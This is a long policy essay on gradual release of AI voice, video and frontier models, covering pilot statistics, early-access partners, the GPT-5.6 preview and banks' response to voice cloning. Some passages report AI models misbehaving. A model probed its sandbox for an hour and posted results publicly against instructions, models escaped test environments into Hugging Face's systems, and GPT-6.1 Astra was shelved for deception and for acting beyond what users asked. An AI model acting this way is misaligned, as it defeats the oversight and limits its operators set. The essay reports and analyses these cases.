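|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 333 | 450,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 3,333 | 45,000 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 in 33,333 | 4,500 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 1,500 |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 1 in 333,333 | 450 |

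After 10,000 clean conversations, the lab can't rule out a rate 30 times higher than the true one. It would need about 300,000 clean conversations to be reasonably confident that the rate was no higher than one in 100,000.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if someone notices every failure. If testers overlook half of them, the chance of detecting at least one in the pilot of 10,000 falls from 9.5% to about 4.9%.

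They also assume that each conversation is an independent test, which isn't true if some people are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is prone to a harmful attachment and has a bad conversation one time in ten, while nobody else ever does. The overall rate is still one in 100,000. A pilot in which 10,000 people each have one conversation has a 9.5% chance of revealing the problem. A pilot in which 100 people each have 100 conversations has only about a 1% chance, because it will probably not include a vulnerable person. To find this kind of failure, the lab needs to include more people in the pilot.

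### Why vetted partners understate misuse

The rule of three applies only to users like those in the pilot. Sora's first artists and other early users made more than 500,000 requests. If none had produced a certain failure, OpenAI could have been fairly confident that the failure happened fewer than six times per million requests from similar users, but it would have learned almost nothing about requests from someone who wanted to humiliate a classmate.

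If one in 10,000 members of the public would use a voice-cloning tool for fraud, a million users would include about 100 fraudsters. A pilot of 1,000 people picked at random would have only about a 9.5% chance of including even one. Vetting partners reduces that chance to nearly zero. The lab therefore can't conclude from a pilot without fraud that it no longer needs vetting, because the vetting may be why there was no fraud.

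The rate of deliberate misuse can also change after release. The rate of accidental failures may stay fairly stable, but once one person finds a way around a filter and posts it online, thousands of others can use it the same day. A lab that multiplies its pilot's misuse rate by its expected number of users will not account for this change.

The lab can fill part of the gap with red teamers. Before previewing its text model GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time on automated attacks, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It was looking mainly for "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. Human experts attacked the model too. OpenAI used the preview's customers to learn whether the safeguards would block or delay legitimate work. This division of labour is sensible because honest customers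 are good at noticing unnecessary refusals. But neither group could tell OpenAI how many people would attack the public version.

### Partners who benefit and partners who defend

Voice Engine's named partners, such as the hospital in Rhode Island, were beneficial users. Their projects showed why the technology was worth having but didn't make anyone else safer from cloned voices.

Anthropic chose its partners differently in April 2026, when it judged that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so much better at hacking that it shouldn't release the model widely. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it instead gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. These repairs last, so they also protect against attackers who use other models. Early access therefore reduced the danger of a later release, as well as providing information about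 it.

This works because the software has owners who can change it, but the benefit depends on reaching enough of them. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, is meant to extend such help. It directs agencies to make AI security tools available to organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also sets up a clearinghouse for government and industry to confirm flaws and distribute repairs.

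For cloned voices, the closest equivalent to a software owner is a bank that identifies callers by voice, because it can change its checks before the developer releases the tool. Telephone companies could also act as defenders, but mostly wouldn't need access to the model. In the New Hampshire case, they needed a better way to stop a caller from displaying someone else's number, which doesn't involve speech generation.

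Companies and academics who build detectors need cloned speech, but a lab could send them recordings without giving them access to the cloning tool. OpenAI did something similar when it published samples of GPT-2's output before releasing the largest version of the model. Forensic examiners could use the same recordings to check whether their methods mistake a cloned voice for a suspect's real voice. Election officials and journalists need to establish quickly whether a suspicious recording is genuine, so a lab could give them a contact who can check whether its system made the recording.

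The largest group of potential victims is much harder to help in this way. Families can agree on a password or call a relative back on a known number, but a lab can't enrol every family in a pilot, and a software update can't make people better at recognising a cloned voice. Sexual deepfakes are harder still to address, because they hurt people even when viewers know they are fake. Social networks could use early access to improve their filters, but the people shown in the videos have no system of their own to fix.

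A sensible early-access programme for voice cloning would include some defenders, but many of them would need samples, advance notice or a checking service more than an account. Such a programme could protect banks fairly well but would do much less for individuals.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

The executive order also asked agencies to design a voluntary process under which a developer could give them access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer would select those partners together. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

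The agencies had 60 days to design the process, but OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 sooner. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to release the model to a small group first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' source attributed the request to the model's capabilities, which resembled those of Anthropic's Mythos. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

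OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with around 20 companies. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which companies were taking part, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved them. Approval would give the government more power than notification, because it could keep a company out of the preview. Axios adds that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer.

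OpenAI objected to making this arrangement permanent. It argued that government control of access "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". It had agreed to the preview because it thought this was the best route to a broad release within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

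OpenAI had a commercial interest in selling the model to more people, but its point about defenders is still a good one. It said that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and most organisations with flaws to fix weren't among the 20 partners. But a small company that receives a powerful tool may need weeks to repair its systems, while an attacker needs to find only one unrepaired flaw. Giving the most important defenders a short head start can therefore be worthwhile, even if it delays access for the others.

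The request to OpenAI was voluntary, but refusing might have been risky. Anthropic had recently withdrawn access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a Commerce Department directive, and OpenAI could reasonably have expected similar treatment.

Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, that the Commerce Department had approved a wide release. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the model further, and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The delay was much shorter than the four and a half months that most subscribers waited for GPT-4o's voice.

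The government finished designing its voluntary process in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The executive order also calls for classified tests to decide which models the process covers. Outsiders may therefore know even less about the standard for releasing these models than about OpenAI's own decisions.

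The process is unlikely to affect speech or video models directly, because under the order the government decides whether to cover a model by assessing its ability to carry out advanced cyber operations. A model that could imitate anyone perfectly but couldn't write code would not be covered.

### Who gets left out?

Early access gives a company time to build products before its competitors can, so a lab or government choosing the first users may favour large, well-connected firms. The secrecy of the American review process raised the same concern about developers. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the rules by September, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A coalition from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the rules.

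Some smaller developers may not need to go through the review, because the White House reportedly plans to exempt lower-cost "open" models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, August 2026). But a developer who hasn't seen the rules can't be sure whether a new model will be exempt.

A lab can reply that any pilot small enough to supervise will leave most people out. This is a reasonable argument for a 12-day preview, since a competitor can make up a 12-day delay. It is weaker for Voice Engine, whose testers could build products on voice cloning while other companies did not know when or whether they would get it. A lab could reduce the unfairness by publishing its criteria and choosing at random among the applicants who meet them. Random selection would suit beneficial uses better than defensive ones, where it makes sense to start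 with the organisations whose failure would hurt the most people.

Testers may also do valuable work without pay, as the artists who leaked access to Sora complained. Early access may be a fair reward for someone who tries a tool and occasionally reports a fault, but probably not for testers a lab relies on to find bugs or promote its product. A lab could pay for the tasks it assigns and leave other use unpaid. To avoid the risk of buying good reviews, it would also need to let paid testers publish criticism.

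Independent researchers object that if a lab picks everyone who can examine a model, it can leave out its harshest critics, and the public can't check the lab's claims. Labs have some reason for caution, because a researcher may leak a dangerous method or publish it too soon. But with a hosted model, the lab can record what researchers do and close their accounts. Toh and Jain would require access for auditors and red teamers at both of their higher tiers, separate from customers' access, so researchers would at least not have to compete with customers for places.

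Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed in September 2026 to voluntary commitments centred on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Audits could make a lab's claims more credible, but they do not fully replace wider research access, because auditors usually check an agreed list of questions and outside researchers may ask others.

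Whole countries can also miss out. A lab may have to exclude some of them for legal reasons, and it may not have the staff to support every language at first. But exclusion doesn't protect residents from people who use the product elsewhere, as the spread of Seedance's videos showed, and it can stop a resident from using the product to speak again after an illness. If none of the first users speak a language, the lab may also not discover until after the general release that its filters miss threats in that language.

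## Do the arguments for gradual deployment hold?

Developers can't find every fault in a model before they launch it. OpenAI based its release policy on this premise, first in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) and then in a 2025 revision, *How we think about safety and alignment*. (OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is generally smarter than humans.) Neither document discusses speech or video specifically, but OpenAI cited iterative deployment when it limited Sora 2 to invited users.

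OpenAI argues that real use reveals faults that tests miss, and that a lab can contain a fault while few people have access. It also argues that society needs time to adapt and that small changes are safer than large ones. People who favour releasing a model often argue that withholding it achieves little, because anyone who wants to misuse it will find another.

### Learning from real use

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that "most expert predictions have been wrong so far" and that planning without experience was therefore very difficult. It wanted "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". This makes a product safer only if real use reveals a problem that tests do not, and the developer notices and fixes it before much harm occurs.

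OpenAI described a good example in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Its staff were testing a model designed to work alone for long periods. They had it enter a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

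OpenAI paused access, turned this and similar failures into new tests, and built a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions. When it replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The episode is strong evidence for learning from use, but not for learning from public use, because no member of the public took part.

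*OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes two critics of OpenAI's approach. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called it "reckless experimenting on the public" and said a gradual rollout may still expose people to harmful behaviour before the developer has dealt with it. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, called the approach an excuse to release products without first testing them properly in isolation.

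OpenAI can reply that some faults appear only in ordinary use. GPT-Live did better than its predecessor on invented prompts about emotional reliance but no better on prompts from real conversations. OpenAI had those conversations only because it had released Advanced Voice Mode two years earlier. Solaiman also accepts that testers may be unable to detect some effects before deployment. But she adds that after deployment it may be hard to trace an effect to a particular system, so a developer can release a model, cause harm and learn nothing from it.

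Whether an experiment is reckless depends a lot on who bears the risk. The blind people who tested Be My Eyes knew they were testing it, and they bore the consequences of its errors, such as ordering a dish that the app had invented. The people whose photographs Grok's users sexualised had not agreed to test anything and might never have used Grok. Chaudhry's objection is therefore fairly weak against the Be My Eyes pilot and very strong against Grok's image editor.

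The learning argument also applies only to lessons that a developer couldn't have learned more easily without a public release. ElevenLabs didn't need one to discover that people would imitate celebrities, and OpenAI didn't need one to discover that Sora 2 could generate SpongeBob. Lessons also make a product safer only if the developer acts on them, and xAI released the editor even though it had already received a warning about sexual images of real people.

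Supporters of openness can reply that if labs learn so much from wide use, outsiders should be able to study the models too. OpenAI itself wrote in 2023 that broader access would lead to "more and better research", and Solaiman points out that when a large company controls a system, outside contributions usually have to serve that company's interests. These are good reasons to give independent researchers more access than customers get, but weaker reasons to publish the weights of a voice-cloning model, because the developer can then no longer act on what it learns about misuse.

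### Containing a fault

OpenAI said it could respond quickly to the long-running model because use was "limited and monitored". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants labs to be more cautious, defends staged release for a similar reason in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He writes that nobody knew in 2019 what GPT-2 would do, and that the point of releasing it gradually was to find out "while still being able to turn the damn thing off". This isn't quite right about GPT-2, since OpenAI could not recall the model sizes it had already published. Mowshowitz also distinguishes open from closed iterative deployment, and argues that a developer can responsibly move much faster with a closed model because it has better options if something goes wrong.

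The harm done before a developer intervenes depends on how fast it occurs and how long the developer takes to stop it, so a delay allows much less harm when few people have access. One analysis found that Grok produced sexualised images at a peak rate of 7,751 an hour. At that rate, a one-day delay would allow about 186,000 images. If xAI had first offered the image editor to a thousandth as many people, and they had behaved in the same way, the same delay would have allowed about 186.

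Stopping a model doesn't undo what it has already produced, though. OpenAI quickly took down the post its model had put on GitHub, but several contestants had already seen it and used the method. Six later record entries cited the post. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company had entered in the contest, also used the discovery and credited it. That copying was harmless, but copies cause much of the harm from a sexual video of a classmate, and closing the account that made the video doesn't remove them from other people's phones.

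A developer can reply that it can at least prevent the next video. OpenAI ended the artists' Sora leak within hours, which would have been impossible if they had leaked the weights. The containment argument is convincing for a monitored, hosted model, especially when each incident does little harm. It is much weaker when a single output can ruin someone's life, and it doesn't apply to published weights at all. OpenAI accepts part of this. In 2025 it wrote that before publishing weights, a developer should consider how a malicious person might modify the model.

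### Time to adapt

According to OpenAI's 2023 statement, a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions "time to understand what's happening", adjust the economy and introduce regulation, and lets them decide what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues already hoped that delaying GPT-2 would help the public get used to a world where it is wise to be more sceptical of what they read. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* restates the case: people can prepare better for powerful AI when they have real systems to think about.

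OpenAI now often calls the goal "resilience". In *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief executive and chief scientist compare AI with the car. They argue that cars became widely beneficial because societies developed seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests, without stopping people from driving. The comparison is less reassuring than they intend, because many of those protections came decades after cars became common, and a great many people died in the meantime.

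To adapt to a new capability, people may need to be told about it, to experience it, or both. A bank that identifies customers by voice needs to know that voice cloning works, and perhaps needs some samples to test, but it doesn't need the public to have the tool. Someone who has never heard a good clone may not believe a warning until they hear one, but a demonstration might be enough to convince them. The adaptation argument therefore supports public demonstrations more clearly than public access.

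The adaptation argument can also justify opposite decisions. OpenAI withheld Voice Engine and asked society to prepare, while Altman defended the rapid launch of Sora 2 partly by arguing that people needed to learn they could no longer trust video. Both decisions could be right, since the products differed and 18 months had passed. But a company that can cite adaptation for either choice should say who needs to adapt, what they need to do and how long it will take.

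Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that AI is improving exponentially, so a society that waits until it can see the effects will respond too late. A longer delay doesn't solve this if nobody is responsible for using the time.

OpenAI has been more specific about cybersecurity. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a possibly brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage. OpenAI wants governments to require AI developers, hosting companies, businesses that offer AI products and users to secure the systems they control before powerful hacking tools become widely available. Outsiders can check whether this happens. When OpenAI announced Voice Engine, it gave the public a much shorter list of steps, but it did make one concrete request, that banks phase out voice checks.

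### Small steps

OpenAI's 2025 statement depends heavily on a prediction about how AI will develop. The company wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump but now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If each system resembles the last, a developer can use its experience with one to make the next safer. OpenAI concluded that in such a world, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It also conceded that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive.

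Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that gradual deployment works best when a developer releases models very often, with small changes each time. He doubted that the changes between OpenAI's systems would always be so small. Mowshowitz lists several models that may already have been jumps in capability, including GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering.

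GPT-4o's voice supports Trager's doubt, because it shows that a step that looks small to users can be large for the people responsible for safety. To users, ChatGPT had gone from a slow voice to a fast one. But the new design fed every user's voice into the model, so OpenAI could no longer prevent cloning simply by refusing voice samples.

A good safety record can also be misleading if the earlier models were too weak to do much damage. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 Preparedness Framework that, in the areas the framework tracks, it had so far been confident its models were safe to deploy partly because of their limitations. It expected that to change soon.

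Even steps that really are small can add up to a large change that nobody has examined as a whole. In September 2023, ChatGPT had five voices and read out its replies. By autumn 2026, any OpenAI API customer could describe a new voice, save it and have it hold phone conversations. OpenAI's card for GPT-Live compares the new models with the one they replaced, which helps a reader judge the latest step but not the total change since 2023.

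This is a criticism of how labs assess small steps, and a lab could answer it by also comparing each model with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI already does something similar for severe risks by asking whether a danger is new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021. It could ask the same about impersonation.

After a series of uneventful releases, people may also change how much evidence they require to justify caution. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, many academics thought the danger was exaggerated, some suspected a publicity stunt, and one AI publication wrote an open letter asking OpenAI to release the model. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI came close to agreeing with these critics. An early version, quoted by Mowshowitz, described the company's caution at the time as "disproportionate" to the apparent power of its systems. The current version uses the word "outsized" instead.

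Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He said it had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one, exactly as iterative deployment requires. He worried that people would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before they could delay a product. Brundage is right that a harmless outcome doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake. OpenAI knew much more about GPT-2 in November 2019 than in February, partly because it had waited.

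Frequent public releases may also make competitors hurry. Mowshowitz calls ChatGPT a "starting gun" that drew far more money and attention to language models, and he argues that a habit of releasing models as soon as they are ready influences other companies. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, and it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms.

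It is hard to tell how much releases have sped up competition in speech and video. In principle, though, when a developer demonstrates a capability publicly without releasing it, rivals learn what is possible but ordinary people can't yet use it.

Publicity can also attract misusers. Solaiman and colleagues attributed public forum discussions about misusing GPT-2 to the media attention after the first announcement, and these discussions had declined by mid-May. A developer can avoid both problems by testing quietly, as OpenAI did before GPT-Live, but then the public gets no notice.

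### Would misusers just use something else?

Solaiman and colleagues concluded in 2019 that OpenAI could no longer rely on withholding GPT-2, because "motivated actors can still replicate results". OpenAI more recently predicted in its cybersecurity action plan that advanced hacking ability would not stay within a few American labs for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. Altman made a similar case for Sora 2, saying that competitors would soon release models without its safeguards.

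How much misuse a developer prevents by withholding a product depends on what share of potential misusers would use another tool instead. If that share is *s*, withholding prevents only 1 − *s* of the misuse. For example, if *s* is 0.9, it prevents a tenth.

Misuse of the other tool may also be harder to trace. A developer that hosts a model can link some misuse to an account, while a model running on a user's own computer may leave no record. Suppose a voice-cloning product would attract 1,000 misusers, and its developer could trace 30% of those who used it and none who switched. The table uses these invented numbers to show what would happen for different values of *s*.

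| Share who would switch (*s*) | Misusers stopped by withholding | Untraced misusers if released | Untraced misusers if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 800 | 700 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 700 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 700 | 900 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 700 | 990 |

In the last two rows, withholding reduces total misuse but increases the amount that nobody can trace. This happens whenever *s* exceeds the share of misusers who would have gone untraced anyway, which is 0.7 here. But tracing is useful only if it leads to a person. In January 2023, ElevenLabs could link a recording to an account, but its free accounts were anonymous.

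Nobody seems to have measured *s*, and it probably varies widely between groups. After Civitai banned models of real people, committed users saved more than 5,000 of the models and uploaded them elsewhere. But people could already sexualise photographs with downloadable models before X added an editor to Grok, and the abuse still grew dramatically once the tool was a click away. Many of those users evidently hadn't looked for an alternative. The 2019 remark about replication was about motivated people, so it is weak evidence of what people do out of boredom.

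Counting misusers can also exaggerate how much harm a developer prevents. Imagine that 900 of the 1,000 misusers are casual and 100 are professional criminals, and that 20% of the casual ones and 95% of the professionals would switch to another tool. Withholding the tool stops 725 people, or nearly three-quarters. But if each professional does 50 times as much harm as a casual misuser, it prevents only about 16% of the harm. A developer worried about pranks and bullying therefore has a better reason to withhold a tool than one worried mainly about organised fraud.

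The value of *s* also depends on what other developers do. If every company releases a tool because it assumes misusers could get it elsewhere, the assumption becomes true. The first company to offer a dangerous capability can't use this excuse. By the time OpenAI previewed Voice Engine in 2024, several companies were already selling voice cloning, so withholding it probably did little to stop a determined fraudster. Microsoft's researchers had more reason to withhold VASA-1, to the extent that fewer competitors offered software that animates a face in real time.

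People with good uses for a tool may also switch to another one, so the same reasoning applies to lost benefits. If a share *b* of patients who can't speak would find another way to recreate their voices, withholding the tool deprives only the remaining 1 − *b*. Suppose 1,000 patients want the tool and *b* is 0.6, while 1,000 people want to misuse it and *s* is 0.9. Withholding it leaves 400 patients without a recreated voice and stops 100 misusers. This is worthwhile only if each of those misusers would have done at least four times as much harm as each patient would have gained.

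Patients would plausibly switch less often than criminals, who don't face the same obstacles. A hospital may have to approve a new supplier and protect its medical records, and a sick person may not have the energy to try three products. But some patients would be happy with a preset voice, as some of Livox's users may have been, and a developer can offer preset voices without offering cloning.

The calculation treats access as all or nothing, but Microsoft's application process and OpenAI's sales team try to separate patients from people who would misuse a cloning tool. If they succeed even moderately well, restricted access is better than withholding the tool entirely or giving it to everyone. Patients without a hospital or company to apply for them still miss out.

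### How OpenAI's policy changed in 2026

OpenAI began the year still strongly committed to broad access. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) called iterative deployment one of the most important things the company had figured out and said the old worry about GPT-2 was "misplaced". But he also wrote that OpenAI would be cautious when uncertain and would relax its limits as it gained evidence. He could imagine periods when it would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

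In June, Altman and Pachocki argued that the world would be safer if many people had powerful AI. They also wanted an international organisation that could help countries slow its development, so that safety work and society could keep up. The next month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that society might need to "buy time" and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace.

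OpenAI slowed down in August. During internal tests, its models had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

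In September, OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any such training run on the most advanced models. On the same day, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown high levels of deception and gone beyond what users asked without checking back. Earlier that month, Altman had written that "pacing is not stopping" (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026).

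In 2025 OpenAI mostly described deployment as a way to find out whether a system was safe, although it allowed for limiting some models to trusted users. By autumn 2026 it wanted evidence before a model had finished training. This change in emphasis is consistent with OpenAI's 2023 statement that it would alter its plans if the risks began to outweigh the benefits.

Some critics distrust the companies' motives. AI developers have asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that they can agree to slow down together, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls this request "a ruse". An agreement among the largest companies could protect them from competitors as well as protecting the public. But OpenAI's pause in August was not part of any such agreement, and OpenAI says the pause was expensive and delayed research.

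OpenAI's new caution applies to hacking and to models that act on their own, but not to imitation or synthetic video. The company released GPT-Live worldwide in July. In September, three weeks after announcing the slowdown, it opened GPT-Live to outside developers, and in October it released an improved version.

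## Did society prepare while access was limited?

When OpenAI previewed Voice Engine in March 2024, it encouraged four steps:

- phasing out voice checks for bank accounts and other sensitive information;
- exploring policies to protect people's voices;
- teaching the public what AI can and can't do, including that it can deceive;
- developing and adopting ways to trace where audio and video come from.

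That June, OpenAI described these as goals of the preview. Voice Engine is a good test of the argument that limited access gives society time to adapt, because OpenAI said what it wanted done and people have had more than two and a half years to do it.

Preparations made after the preview are hard to attribute to it because other companies were already selling voice cloning. ElevenLabs had reached a valuation of $1.1 billion in January 2024, according to Entrepreneur. A bank or parliament that acted after March 2024 may have been responding to the preview, to products already on sale or to a scandal.

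### Have banks stopped trusting voices?

Banks had reason to distrust voice authentication before OpenAI's announcement. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used an ElevenLabs clone of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank. The next month a Guardian journalist got past the voice check at Centrelink, Australia's welfare service, in a similar way. Two weeks before the announcement, the security company Pindrop reported that criminals were using synthetic voices to get past automated phone checks, according to CX Today's *OpenAI Warns Businesses to Phase Out Voice-Based Authentication*. Unlike the two journalists, Pindrop had a commercial interest in reporting such attacks, because it sells protection against them.

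At least one company, ValidSoft, openly resisted OpenAI's request. Its *Security Implications of OpenAI's Voice Engine* (2024) called stepping back from voice authentication misguided. ValidSoft has a commercial interest in this view because it sells voice biometrics, but a bank does have to replace a voice check with something. Passwords and security questions, such as a mother's maiden name, have their own weaknesses, and criminals have been stealing the answers for decades.

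Some institutions adopted voice authentication after OpenAI had asked them to abandon it. Bank of Ireland announced voice biometrics for telephone customers in May 2024, according to Biometric Update, hoping to speed up the more than 11,000 calls it received each day. Truity Credit Union, in the United States, told its members that a voiceprint was "virtually impossible to fake or duplicate", a claim that is very hard to defend given the experiments with cloned voices.

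Sam Altman returned to the subject on 22 July 2025, at a Federal Reserve conference on bank regulation. He warned of a "significant impending fraud crisis", Fortune (2025) reported, and said it terrified him that some institutions still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity. "AI has fully defeated that," he said, according to Banker & Tradesman. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, moderated the discussion.

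Altman also predicted that "some bad actor is going to release it", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of AI fraud crisis 'very soon'*. If he meant voice cloning, the prediction was late, because anyone with a few dollars had been able to buy the technology for two and a half years. His complaint implies that at least some banks had not acted on OpenAI's request 16 months after OpenAI made it.

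A week later, American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reported that banks were reconsidering how far they could rely on biometrics. Many seem to have kept the voice check and added other checks. Wells Fargo told KQED, a Californian broadcaster, that customers could use its Voice Verification only with another proof of identity. In August, ABA Banking Journal (2026) described American banks exploring software to detect synthetic speech during calls, usually as one layer among several. Italian banks were still explaining their defences against cloned voices in October, in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Voice cloning e banche* (2026).

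A second check can help a great deal. Suppose a clone passes the voice check half the time, and a thief can intercept a one-time password in one case out of 20. If the two are unrelated, the thief gets in once in 40 attempts. But they may be related. Pindrop found that fraudsters had used fake voices to change the email and home addresses on customers' accounts, which can let them receive the one-time password too. A bank that accepts a voice alone for small changes may therefore weaken the check it uses for large payments.

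American regulators had recommended combining several identity checks well before the preview. According to a summary by the consultancy Anaptyss, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which coordinates US bank supervisors, said in 2021 that a single check was inadequate for high-risk transactions. The standards body NIST has long allowed people logging in to government systems to use a biometric only with a physical device, such as a phone or security key, and it updated these rules in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). This advice is milder than OpenAI's, because a bank can follow it and still use voice as one of its checks.

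Some technology companies left the voice biometrics market while others stayed. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for its voice-recognition service in May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*. Its customers could move their voice checks to Pindrop. Google also left the market. A consultant quoted in CX Today's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* said better synthetic speech had increased the risk to the companies' reputations, but also that their products had never suited large banks.

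Microsoft soon stopped retreating from voice authentication. Its *Use voice biometrics to authenticate for increased security* (2026) announced a new voice check for its call-centre software, with general availability planned for 15 September 2026. Microsoft was now selling businesses a way to verify people by voice, while requiring its own customers to apply for permission to clone one. According to Microsoft, a related preview offered one-time passwords as an option, so each business could decide how much to rely on the voice.

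It is hard to tell how many banks have dropped voice checks altogether, because banks don't like to discuss their security. A customer of the British bank Halifax complained that it wouldn't explain why he couldn't use voice recognition. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, ruled that the bank's silence was not unfair. Such secrecy is sensible for security, but it means that a bank could follow or ignore OpenAI's advice without outsiders finding out.

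### Who has a right to a voice or face?

Lawmakers have done more than banks to prepare, though they have been quicker to protect people from sexual imagery than from imitation in general. The table shows where things stood in early December 2026.

| Law | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act, Tennessee | Commercial and other unauthorised uses of a person's voice or likeness, including imitations, and tools made mainly for that purpose | In force since 1 July 2024 |
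| TAKE IT DOWN Act, United States | Intimate images of identifiable people, real or AI-made, that someone publishes without consent | Criminal ban in force since May 2025, platform duties since May 2026 |
| NO FAKES Act, United States | Digital replicas of anyone's voice or visual likeness without permission | A Senate committee approved it in June 2026, but it is not law |
| Danish likeness bill | Sharing realistic digital imitations of a person without consent | Before parliament, with a hoped-for start at the new year |

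Tennessee's governor signed the ELVIS Act on 21 March 2024, eight days before OpenAI announced the Voice Engine tests. The state's music industry had pushed for the law, which lets record companies sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract and also protects people who aren't famous. A company can be liable for offering software whose main purpose is to imitate people without permission, but this probably doesn't cover a general cloning tool with many legitimate customers.

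The TAKE IT DOWN Act is narrower but applies nationwide. *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, by the Swedish law firm Lindahl, explains that the Act makes publishing intimate images without consent a crime, whether the images are authentic or fake, and requires platforms to have a process for removing them within 48 hours of a victim's report. Congress gave platforms a year to set up that process. Grok users flooded X with sexualised images in January 2026, four months before the deadline, so many victims could not yet rely on the 48-hour rule. The Act also does not cover cloned voices in phone calls.

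The NO FAKES Act would fill much of the gap. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that it would create a federal intellectual property right for every individual and make people and companies liable for producing or distributing an unauthorised replica. Senators had introduced earlier versions since 2023, but all of them stalled, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. The Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the current version on 18 June 2026 (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). It still needed votes in the full Senate and the House, and Tech Jacks Solutions reported that the House companion bill had not yet been through committee.

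The vote was unanimous, but some senators had reservations. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that three Republicans raised concerns about free speech and that a Democrat, Alex Padilla, raised concerns about the obligations the bill would put on platforms. These concerns are serious because a law strict enough to stop a convincing fake of a politician could also cover a comedian's impression, and a platform that fears liability may remove both.

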